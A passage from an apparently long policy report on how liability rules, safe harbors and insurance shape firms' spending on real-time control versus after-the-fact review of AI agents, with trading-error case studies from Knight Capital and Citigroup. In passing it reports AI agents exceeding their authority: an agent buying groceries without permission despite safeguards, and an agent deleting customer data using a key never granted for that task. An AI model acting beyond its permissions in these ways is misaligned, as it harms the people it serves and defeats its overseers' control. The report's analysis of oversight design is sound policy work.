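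Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the statute must also aim to prevent the type of accident that occurred, and the victim must belong to the group it protects. The classic example is the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A shipowner had not built the animal pens that the law required, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the law was meant to prevent disease, so the plaintiff could not rely on the breach.

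Not every state goes this far. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant show that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Some states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. A statute may also restrict how it can be used in private suits, so a plaintiff has to check its enforcement provisions.

These conditions make it riskier for a firm to ignore a duty to control than a duty to keep records. If a law required a confirmation step before an agent deleted customer data, an unconfirmed deletion would be the kind of accident the law was meant to prevent. A firm that lacked only a required log could argue that the log would not have stopped the deletion. The missing log would matter more if the agent had overcharged customers for months, because someone reading the log might have stopped it.

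In the running example, a firm that already has review adds control only if it thinks a court is at least 62.5% likely to hold it liable for the omission. A statute that plainly requires control could raise that likelihood close to 100%, which would be enough for the firm to add it. A firm that has control but lacks review adds review only if it thinks liability for the omission is at least about 94% likely. Even a statute that plainly requires review might not lead the firm to add it if a few victims don't sue or can't show what review would have caught.

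The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar rule for defects. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the victim shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Once article 14 applies, a consumer injured by a high-risk system without a working way to stop it could try to use this presumption, which the manufacturer may rebut.

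Complying with a statute usually helps a defendant less than violating one hurts it. Under the Restatement, compliance is evidence of care, but a court may still find that a reasonable firm would have done more, just as Judge Hand found that following industry custom was not enough. Under Colorado's law, compliance is no defense to a breach of any other law. European manufacturers have a narrow defense if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, but a legal requirement would rarely be the reason a safeguard was missing.

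Compliance protects a defendant more when a statute gives it legal effect. Under Ohio's cybersecurity law, compliance is a full defense to the claims the law covers. A Texas product liability statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, though a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. Federal approval can also block some claims over medical devices. No comparable federal standard exists for AI agents in general, so the Texas presumption is unlikely to help their developers much.

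Compliance that counts only as evidence can still change what a firm spends money on. Suppose the firm with after-the-fact review thinks a court is 70% likely to hold it liable for lacking real-time control. If a record of compliance with a documentation law persuades its lawyers that the risk is only 60%, real-time control is no longer worth buying.

### The dispute over safe harbors

One argument for a safe harbor is that it gives firms certainty. The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, which presents the RISE Act, argues that differing state rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. Uncertainty can also lead firms to buy safeguards that cost more than they are worth. The firm with the 89% automatic check might fear a jury and add a review that costs $62,000 a year more than the harm it prevents.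 A safe harbor that accepted the automatic check on its own would avoid that waste.

Another argument for protection, which Haykel explains, is that developers with less to fear from lawsuits may let outsiders see how they build and test their systems. The same reasoning applies to internal review. In an earlier version of the example, a firm paid for 30% of the harm without review and 40% with it, so it bought nothing. A cut in damages of just over 6.25% in return for reviewing would lead the firm to buy review, saving society $650,000 a year.

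Critics doubt that the conditions will lead companies to adopt good safeguards. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* argues that Ohio's law denies victims compensation and encourages a race to the bottom. Ohio accepts any of several frameworks, so a company has little reason to choose a strict one if a less demanding one earns the same defense. Ohio requires a company to comply with its program, while Utah requires only reasonable compliance, a standard that Quinn Emanuel thinks may protect more companies.

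Haykel also warns that the private auditors under SB 813 would compete for developers' business, which could make them lenient. An audit could become obsolete within months, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Haykel points out that OpenAI's Operator agent bought a journalist $31.43 of groceries without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent that. If developers cannot yet tell whether a safeguard works, legislators have little basis for granting immunity to those that install it.

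These objections are strongest against full immunity, and Haykel suggests several narrower protections. One would cap the damages a certified developer owes. The developer would still have some incentive to prevent small losses, but above the cap the effect would be the same as having limited assets. A rich firm with a $50 million cap and a possible $400 million loss would behave like the judgment-proof firm described earlier and buy neither control nor review. Reducing damages by a percentage would be safer, because the firm would still pay part of every additional dollar of harm.

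Haykel also suggests protecting developers only from claims by customers who chose to use the agent. Under that rule, PocketOS might have lost its claim against Cursor's maker, while the renters kept theirs. This is reasonable if customers can judge the agent's safety and negotiate over its price. It also preserves the developer's incentive to prevent harm to strangers, whom the market protects least because they cannot switch to a safer supplier.

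A safe harbor for review seems most useful where firms would otherwise do nothing or avoid looking for errors, and most harmful where liability already leads them to use real-time control. A legislator who does not know which situation applies should offer a small percentage cut in liability, though even that could lead firms that expect to pay for only part of the harm to replace control with review.

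### Drafting a condition around results

A condition based only on the absence of accidents would be a poor substitute for one based on paperwork. The judgment-proof firm, with a 1-in-200 chance of disaster each year, has about a 95% chance of avoiding one for ten years even with no safeguards. For rare harms, a legislator has to look at how safeguards perform in tests. Legislators can apply the following checks to a draft before it becomes law.

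1. **Price the cheapest way to qualify.** Work out the least a firm could spend while meeting every word of the condition, and how much harm would remain. If a signed form would do, assume that some firms will sign the form and do nothing else.
2. **Test the safeguard with planted errors.** Someone independent should choose the errors and keep them secret. Out of 50 planted errors, a control that stops 80% would catch about 40, while an approver who catches 13.6% would catch about seven. Even a small test can tell these apart.
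3. **Count false stops too.** Otherwise a firm could pass by blocking nearly everything during the test and loosening the filter afterward. The test should use the settings that the firm uses in ordinary work.
4. **Check the route that caused the harm.** Railway delayed deletions through its dashboard but not through its API. A condition that asked only whether the company had a deletion delay would have protected it for the very deletion that the delay missed.
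5. **Match the safeguard to the harm.** Require control for fast or irreversible actions. For slow and reversible errors, measure how soon the firm finds a planted error and how much of its effect the firm can undo.
6. **Reward discovery only when repair follows.** A firm that finds a flaw should have to limit the agent promptly, fix the flaw within a set time and tell the people it harmed. Texas's testing defense lacks such a condition.
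7. **Recalculate the firm's budget with the reward included.** If the reward makes it cheaper to drop a worthwhile safeguard, reduce the reward or add that safeguard to the condition.

A small deployer may be unable to pay an independent tester to run these tests. A developer could pay for one set of tests and share the results with customers that use the agent with the same permissions and filters. A customer that gives the agent wider access should need a new test, because the old one didn't cover what the agent can now do.

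## Reading what an insurer asks for

An insurer can also reward a firm for particular safeguards through its premiums and conditions of cover. Unlike a legislature, an insurer loses money when it rewards the wrong safeguards. But it can reward only the safeguards it can check, so an insurance policy's effect on a firm's budget depends largely on which ones those are.

### What the insurer can verify

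Insurance weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm because the insurer pays for it. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the firm in the running example is liable for all the harm its agents cause and buys full cover at a premium that stays the same whatever safeguards it has. Control and review would cost the firm money and save it nothing, so it buys neither. An insurer that foresees this has to charge at least $2,000,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm would have spent $990,000 a year on average, so protection against bad luck would cost it over a million dollars a year extra.

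An insurer that could verify both safeguards would base its premium on the harm that remains under each combination. Before overheads and profit, the fair premiums are $2,000,000 with neither safeguard, $1,200,000 with review, $400,000 with control and $240,000 with both. An insurer that can verify only one safeguard has to assume the other is missing. The next table gives the firm's yearly cost in dollars, including the safeguards and the premium.

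| Safeguards | Insurer verifies neither | Only review | Only control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Review alone | 2,150,000 | 1,350,000 | 2,150,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Control alone | 2,600,000 | 2,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both | 2,750,000 | 1,950,000 | 1,150,000 | 990,000 |

If the insurer can verify both real-time control and after-the-fact review, the firm adopts both, which is also best for society. If the insurer can verify only review records, the firm adopts review alone, as it did under the safe harbor for documented review.

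The table also shows how much an insurer could spend on an inspection each year before the inspection cost more than it saved. The limit is $360,000 for testing control if the insurer already verifies review, but only $10,000 for checking review if it already verifies control. Checking review would be worth much more for errors that are slow and reversible.

When errors are frequent, the insurer may not need to inspect anything. The firm would make about 50 claims a year without control and about ten with it, so the insurer could learn most of what it wants to know from a single year's claims. If each dollar of claims raised later premiums by a dollar, the firm would eventually pay for all the harm, so it would buy both safeguards. It could avoid the higher premiums by changing insurers, unless the new one asked for its claims history. Relying on past claims fails for rare disasters, because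 even a firm with no safeguards will usually have a clean record.

### Deductibles, limits, exclusions and conditions

Most policies leave part of the loss with the firm, and how they divide it can favor one safeguard over the other. Suppose the premium is flat and the policy has a $20,000 deductible, meaning the firm pays the first $20,000 of the loss from each error. Control prevents 40 errors, which saves the firm $800,000, more than the $600,000 that control costs. Review saves the firm nothing, because it cuts each loss from $40,000 to $24,000 and the firm pays $20,000 either way.

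A deductible on each claim therefore pushes firms toward control, for the same reason that a judgment-proof firm gains nothing from safeguards that only make a loss smaller. In this example, the firm buys control once the deductible passes $15,000 but adds review only once it passes $39,000, which is nearly the whole loss.

A yearly deductible has much less effect. If the firm pays the first $200,000 of each year's losses, five errors use up that amount. The firm expects ten errors even with control, so it can expect to pay the full deductible either way. If it instead pays a fixed percentage of every loss, its thresholds for each safeguard are the same as those of a strictly liable firm that pays for that share of the harm.

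A limit, the most the insurer will pay, can favor review. With a flat premium, no deductible and a yearly limit of $1,000,000, the firm would cover about $1,000,000 itself in an average year without safeguards, $200,000 with review and nothing with control. Including the cost of the safeguards, review costs the firm $350,000 and control $600,000.

An exclusion removes one kind of loss from a policy's coverage. A firm that can afford to pay for that loss has the same incentives to prevent it as if it were uninsured. If a policy covers mistaken payments but excludes leaked files, for example, the firm has more reason to control its agents' messages than their payments. If the firm can't afford to pay, the exclusion may leave victims with nobody to collect from.

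A policy condition ends or suspends the cover unless the firm takes a stated precaution. The risk of losing all its cover gives a firm a strong reason to meet the condition but little reason to do more. Suppose a flat-rate policy requires a person to approve every agent action. The firm could keep its cover by hiring the $50,000 approver who catches 13.6% of errors, even though $1,728,000 of harm would remain.

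*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends human approval only where judgment changes the outcome, with a log of who approved what and when. An insurer could use the times in such a log to spot approvals made too quickly for the person to have reviewed the action.

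Checking a condition costs an insurer less if it waits for a claim, because it then has to examine 50 errors instead of a million actions. But the firm does not know beforehand whether it is covered. If one careless approval is enough to lose a claim, the firm again pays for its approvers' lapses, and it has the same reason to overspend on automatic blocks as it does under negligence.

### Exclusions and new wording in ordinary policies

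Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so an AI-related loss fell under whichever policy covered that type of harm. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with hacking about twenty years ago, when insurers realized that ordinary policies were covering losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

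In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
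- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work.

An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, and that the insurers probably planned to adopt them soon. The first form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any trained model that can create content such as text or code. Nearly every current agent would fit that definition. Lyons expects disputes over how much the exclusions cover.

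These exclusions apply however good a firm's safeguards are. A wealthy firm then bears the full cost of its agents' accidents, which gives it more reason to prevent them. The exclusions matter less for the errors in the running example, because a payment to the wrong account is not normally an injury or property damage.

By contrast, most cyber insurers are clarifying how existing terms apply instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The article says MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. QBE says it still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley says it is developing new cover.

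Most cyber policies pay after a security event such as unauthorized access, but an agent can do damage with access that its deployer gave it. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat the loss as a cyber event. The PocketOS deletion would probably be a borderline case, because the agent used a genuine key that nobody had given it for the task. A firm whose policy covers damage by intruders but not its own agents' mistakes should expect to pay for those mistakes and budget for preventing them.

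### Specialist cover and insurers that block actions

Claims Journal lists Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL among the sellers of AI-specific insurance, with cover that includes models performing worse than expected, false output and intellectual property infringement. Klaimee, a startup, advertises liability insurance, a risk evaluation, certification and the documents that corporate buyers demand, all in under 24 hours. An insurer may be able to run automated attacks on an agent in that time, but it can't find out whether the people approving the agent's actions still pay attention in their third month.

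AgentInsured, a website advertising insurance due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, lists exclusions that resemble safeguard requirements. The insurance would not cover losses from output that no person reviewed when the policy required review, from model changes that nobody had approved, or from leaks caused by failing to install a published security patch. These terms come from promotional material, not an issued policy, but they show how an insurer could favor human approval and maintenance over automatic blocks.

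Some startups want to improve the safeguards themselves. According to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, Mount attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses, helps fix them and insures the remaining risk. Harbor goes further by checking every decision a company's agents make against the company's own rules and blocking any that break them, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It also makes an inventory of the agents, measures an agent's risk again whenever its model, tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains.

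An insurer that operates the control doesn't have to rely on the customer's word about it, so in the running example it could confidently offer the $400,000 premium. Harbor argues that paying for losses gives an insurer every reason to make its controls work. This is true of missed errors but not of false stops, because the customer bears those losses.

An insurer might tighten its filter to stop 93.4% of errors instead of 80%, which would add 81,000 false stops a year. These figures correspond to the first stage of Anthropic's check. The insurer would save $268,000 in claims, but the customer would lose more than that if each false stop cost it more than $3.31. Because Harbor applies the customer's own rules, the customer keeps some say over how strict the filter is. An insurer that wrote the rules itself would tend to block too much.

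### What AIUC-1 requires

According to Fortune (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines audits, a standard for AI agents, and liability insurance priced by how safe the system is. The company compares its plan to the crash-test standards that car insurers built. AIUC included the July 2026 version of its standard, AIUC-1, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard separates what a firm "should" do from what it "may" do.

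| Safeguard | What a firm should do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Allow only approved tools, check commands before they run, and cap transactions | Run the agent's code in an isolated environment |
| Human approval | No general requirement | Require confirmation of high-risk actions |
| Logs | Record inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store them securely | Record every tool call and approval, and make tampering detectable |
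| Review | Watch for actions outside the agent's authority | Study patterns in how the agent uses its tools |
| Outside tests | Have experts try to make the agent misuse its tools at least every three months | Nothing further |

AIUC-1 therefore relies more on automatic blocks than on human approval, and it calls for firms to keep logs but doesn't clearly call for anyone to study the agent's authorized actions. A firm in the running example that did only what the standard calls for would end up close to control alone, at a cost to society of about $1,000,000. The standard works much better against fast errors than slow ones. An agent that sets a subscription price too high is using an approved tool within its authority, so it might pass every check while overcharging customers for a year.

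AIUC-1 also includes plans for failures, with steps such as freezing the system and telling customers, but none of its listed controls requires a firm to show that it can reverse what an agent has done. In the same response, AIUC suggests that financial institutions track how long they take to detect, contain and reverse errors. Tracking this would be a useful addition to AIUC's own standard.

The outside tests are the most valuable part because they measure whether the safeguards work. External auditors examine the firm's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in such checks and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". It also recognizes a limit to the comparison with crash tests. Cars of the same model crumple in much the same way, but two firms can give the same agent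 very different permissions, so a test of the underlying model does not show that a particular firm's agent is under control.

### Evidence from monitored drivers

Car insurance provides the best measurement of what happens when an insurer monitors its customers. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a tracking device into their cars. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months, and beeped when the driver did something that would lower their score.

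Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to account for other changes over the same period. Careful drivers are more likely to volunteer, so simply comparing monitored with unmonitored drivers would have mixed that difference with the effect of monitoring. Monitored drivers made 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than afterward. The device was active for only 142 days on average, so the researchers estimate a reduction of about 30% for a full six months. They found no comparable change between later periods, when nobody was being tracked, which makes it unlikely that the two groups' claims were just following different trends.

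This is strong evidence that monitoring by an insurer can lead people to take more care, but several details limit what it implies for AI agents. The device could beep at drivers but not brake for them, so the improvement came from drivers who wanted a discount. An AI agent will not behave better to lower its deployer's premium, but the people who set its permissions and answer its alerts might.

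The extra care also ended when the monitoring ended. A firm could likewise tighten a filter for an annual audit and loosen it the next day, which is a reason to prefer continuous checks like Harbor's. AIUC-1's quarterly tests leave shorter gaps than an annual audit, but a firm that knew the dates could still prepare for them.

Insurers could also overestimate how much monitoring reduces claims. When drivers were monitored, changes in how they drove explained only 64% of the gap in claims between them and unmonitored drivers. The rest existed because safer drivers had signed up. Similarly, if firms that accept monitoring of their AI agents make half as many claims as other firms, much of that difference may have existed before the monitoring began.

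Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring program, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid it. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, puts the overall gain at about $13 per driver per year, two thirds of it from safer driving. Firms may be even more reluctant to share an AI agent's logs, because the logs contain business secrets and a plaintiff might obtain them. The car insurer kept its promise not to use tracking data when handling claims, but an insurer of AI agents may be less willing to make that promise.

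### Whether insurers can act as private regulators

Some researchers hope that insurers will raise safety standards where legislators have not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and develops common standards and monitoring. The precedents it cites include Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, and the Closed Claims Project, in which American anesthesiologists studied old malpractice claims to learn what was injuring patients.

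Insurers have some advantages over courts and legislatures. They can change a requirement at the next renewal, compare hundreds of customers and charge for small differences in risk. They can also give a firm a reason to be careful when its assets are too small for liability alone to do so, because a fair premium reflects the whole loss up to the policy limit. But such a firm has little reason to buy that insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

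Scarce data is an obstacle, especially for rare disasters. Frequent small errors will generate claims quickly, and blocked actions and near misses can supply even more information. Each new model also makes the existing record less relevant. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the AI industry is still discovering which security controls it needs to contain its models. An insurer can hardly set the right discount for a control if nobody has measured its effect.

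Correlated losses are a harder problem because more data will not remove them. Insurance works well when customers' accidents are independent, but many firms' agents run on the same few models. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how 341 malicious add-ons in one marketplace compromised more than 9,000 installations of an agent called OpenClaw.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1-in-200 chance a year of a $400 million loss. Expected losses are $200 million a year. If the losses are independent, in most years the insurer will pay for at most one. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the insurer has a 1-in-200 chance each year of owing $40 billion. That is more than twice the size of the cyber insurance market, which Munich Re put at nearly $15 billion for 2025.

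An insurer that cannot pay $40 billion is itself judgment-proof. It has little financial reason to demand safeguards against a shared failure that would bankrupt it, and more reason to exclude such failures from coverage, as some cyber insurers are already discussing. For catastrophes, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* looks to other arrangements, including government backstops and an insurer owned jointly by frontier developers.

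Insurers also care only about harm that leads to claims. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, the fair premiums in the running example fall to 30% of their earlier level, and the firm chooses review alone for $510,000, as it would without insurance. A sensible liability insurer will also ask for paperwork if courts give it too much weight. Insurance can correct for a firm's ignorance or lack of assets, but it passes most faults in the liability rule on to the firm.

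The record of cyber insurance is mixed. After ransomware claims surged around 2020, many insurers made cover depend on multi-factor authentication, an extra login check that stops an intruder who has only a stolen password. This suggests insurers can get firms to adopt a specific control when it is cheap and easy to verify. It is unclear how many attacks the requirement prevented, because the attacks also gave companies their own reasons to improve security.

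Insurers may even have weakened after-the-fact review. Schwarcz and colleagues found that breach lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly opposed to written reports. A report that helps a plaintiff costs the insurer money now, and the insurer benefits from preventing the next attack only if the customer stays. Insurers of AI agents will have the same reason to discourage written reports unless they share what they learn from incidents.

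Insurers therefore seem most likely to improve automatic blocks against frequent, measurable errors. They are less likely to improve human approval, which is hard for outsiders to judge, or safeguards against failures that affect many customers at once.

### Clauses to check before buying

A buyer can use the following checks to work out how a policy will affect its safety budget and whether the policy will pay.

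1. Ask for the premium with and without each safeguard. If control costs $600,000 and lowers the premium by $100,000, the firm will need other reasons to buy it.
2. Find the event that triggers payment. A policy that requires unauthorized access may not cover an agent that misuses access the firm gave it.
3. Look for AI exclusions in every policy the firm holds, and compare their definitions of AI. A specialist policy may use a narrower definition than the exclusion it is supposed to make up for.
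4. Check which losses count. Customers' financial losses, the firm's own lost income and the cost of restoring data may need separate cover.
5. Find out whether a repeated error is one event or many. If an agent makes the same $500 mistake 1,000 times and the deductible is $20,000, the insurer pays $480,000 if it counts one event and nothing if it counts a thousand.
6. Read what happens if the firm misses a required precaution. A fair clause removes cover only for losses that the precaution would have prevented. A harsh one voids the policy because of a missing log that had nothing to do with the accident.
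7. Check which changes the firm must report. Developers update models often, and a firm could lose its cover through an update that it did not choose.
8. Ask whether the insurer can use monitoring data to refuse a claim or raise the premium, and who else may see the data.
9. If the insurer can block actions, settle who sets the filter, who can override it and who pays for false stops.
10. Make sure that the firm may write a technical report after an incident and give it to its engineers without the insurer's consent.
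11. Look for a limit or exclusion that applies when one model's failure harms many customers at once, since a firm that relies on a popular model is most likely to need the cover then.

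## Checking the prediction against automated trading

Trading firms faced the choice between real-time control and after-the-fact review before AI agents existed. A trading program can send thousands of orders a minute, and the firm that runs it usually pays for the program's mistakes. In the running example, a firm that pays for nearly all the harm buys both safeguards. If real firms behaved the same way, trading firms would have installed good controls without an order from a regulator, but some large ones did not.

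### From legal responsibility to compulsory blocks

By 2010 many American brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifying code. The orders went either through the broker's systems or straight to the exchange. Traders called the arrangement "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way. Skipping the checks saved time, which mattered to customers whose strategies depended on speed.

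When the SEC, the American securities regulator, banned naked access, it noted that a broker was already legally responsible for all trading under its code (SEC 2010). Even so, some brokers could neither see nor stop their customers' orders, and some relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

The SEC was mainly worried about speed. In its example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also cited May 6, 2010, when prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, to show how fast markets could move.

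The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires real-time control. A broker's systems must automatically reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier ones. One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades toward the limit and block further orders once those trades had exceeded it. The SEC refused because a fast program could build up a large exposure before it showed up in completed trades.

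The rule relies on after-the-fact review for other tasks. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, but they can look for fraud and manipulation later. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the result, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The rule therefore uses real-time control for harm that is done within seconds and review for misconduct that may show up only as a pattern across many trades.

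The rule also requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the safeguards, although the broker may assign some of them to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges' tools but kept the primary responsibility with the brokers, even though some commenters argued that exchanges were in the best position to block bad orders. The firm responsible for an order must therefore also be able to stop it.

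The SEC required controls "reasonably designed" for each broker's business instead of setting the limits itself. This flexible standard resembles due care. The SEC also expected that many brokers trading for themselves or for ordinary customers would already largely comply. Knight Capital did both kinds of trading.

### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in U.S.-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight agreed to the order as a settlement, without admitting or denying its findings.

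Knight's automated router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it, and did not retest the function.

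In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, or software switch, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

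When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept sending smaller orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

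Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, but their main monitoring tool could not stop orders. It showed trades only after execution, sent no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know the limits and spot trouble themselves. In heavy trading, its reports were also late and inaccurate. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

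Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

Knight did have some real-time controls. It checked orders before they reached the router, and it had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group. But like Railway's delay on dashboard deletions, these controls did not cover the route the error took.

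### Why a $460 million loss was not enough of a threat

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, 2.6% of its loss, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. If Knight lost money at an even rate over the 45 minutes, it lost the amount of the penalty about every 70 seconds. Knight's main financial reason to avoid such an accident was therefore the loss itself.

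Knight also affected other traders. In 75 stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. Some traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, so part of this effect was a transfer between them. Knight probably bore most of the net harm, yet it lacked an adequate control at the router.

Limited assets could explain some of this. The loss left Knight short of capital, and a firm may ignore any part of a possible loss that it could not pay. But some of the missing precautions were very cheap. A second technician's check costing, say, $500 per installation would have been worth buying if it reduced the chance of a $460 million loss by slightly more than one in a million. Even for a firm that expected to pay no more than $100 million, the check would have needed to reduce that chance by only five in a million.

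More likely, Knight did not recognize the risk. Having to pay for an error affects a firm's spending only if the firm thinks the error might happen. If the firm in the running example expected five errors a year instead of 50, it would buy neither safeguard, even if it had to pay for all the harm. It would buy both only if damages exceeded nine times the harm.

Reviews could have corrected Knight's estimate, but the reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Testing the router with planted errors might have shown that nothing would stop it from sending duplicate orders.

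Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. Paying for the error led Knight to improve its controls, but only against a repeat of the same error. The SEC criticized Knight for not considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

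The chief executive's certification did not help either. Like documentation that earns a firm immunity, a certification is only as reliable as the checks it is based on. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated the wording as an unintentional drafting error. He believed that the controls complied, so he would presumably have signed the correct version too.

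Knight's failure does not show that liability has no effect, because firms that installed good controls for fear of a similar loss would not appear in an SEC order. The case is also discouraging for supporters of direct regulation, since the market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when it failed.

### Citigroup on May 2, 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London broker had many more controls than Knight but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British markets regulator, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A price feed was down, so the one field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right.

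The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were for soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A second window showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

| Stage | Value stopped or sold | Value still active |
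|---|---|---|
| Original mistaken order | | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks when the trader entered the order | $248 billion stopped | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading system did not accept | $7 billion stopped | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion stopped | $26 billion |
| Sales before the trader canceled the rest | $1.4 billion sold | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value, but the human approval step stopped none of it, even though the total on the screen was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. One trader's mistake is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the testers' poor results in Anthropic's experiment.

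The staff who were supposed to monitor trading in real time did no better. The desk that normally watched these orders had handed the task to another desk because of planned leave, and the second desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order. About 11 minutes after placing the order, the trader had noticed the error from a risk report.

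That look at the risk report still helped, because $24.6 billion of orders remained active when the trader canceled them. The trading program was spreading the sales over the day, which left time for a person to intervene, whereas Knight's router sent orders as fast as it could.

Citigroup lost $48 million. At the same time, several European share indexes fell sharply for a few minutes, one by just over 4%. According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, and the London desk added one 11 days after the error. The delay is hard to explain by cost, since the company already knew how to build the block and could install it within two weeks.

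Another control suspended trading in a share when the price moved too far from its level at the start of the order. Staff weakened this control in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, by raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. That probably reduced false stops, but nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the 2022 error.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, lists years of warnings that Citigroup received about its weaknesses. In August 2020 the company's auditors found that nobody in its European business was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. An audit of the trading desk's business that November tested 31 controls, few of them automatic. Twenty-three were designed to detect problems and only eight to prevent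 them.

The regulator also told the company in 2020 that it had too few preventive controls. In a 2021 self-assessment, Citigroup found weaknesses in all 11 areas the regulator had raised, and it listed 59 actions to take. The company fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, but in May 2022 the London desk still had no block on an order's total value.

In May 2021, a software bug turned off a control against duplicate orders, and the system sent more than a million orders for one share. Monitoring staff received no warning because the alerts came from the control that the bug had disabled. A review that looks only at a control's alerts would miss many of the errors the control fails to catch, so firms that run AI agents should also check the agents' actions and their results directly.

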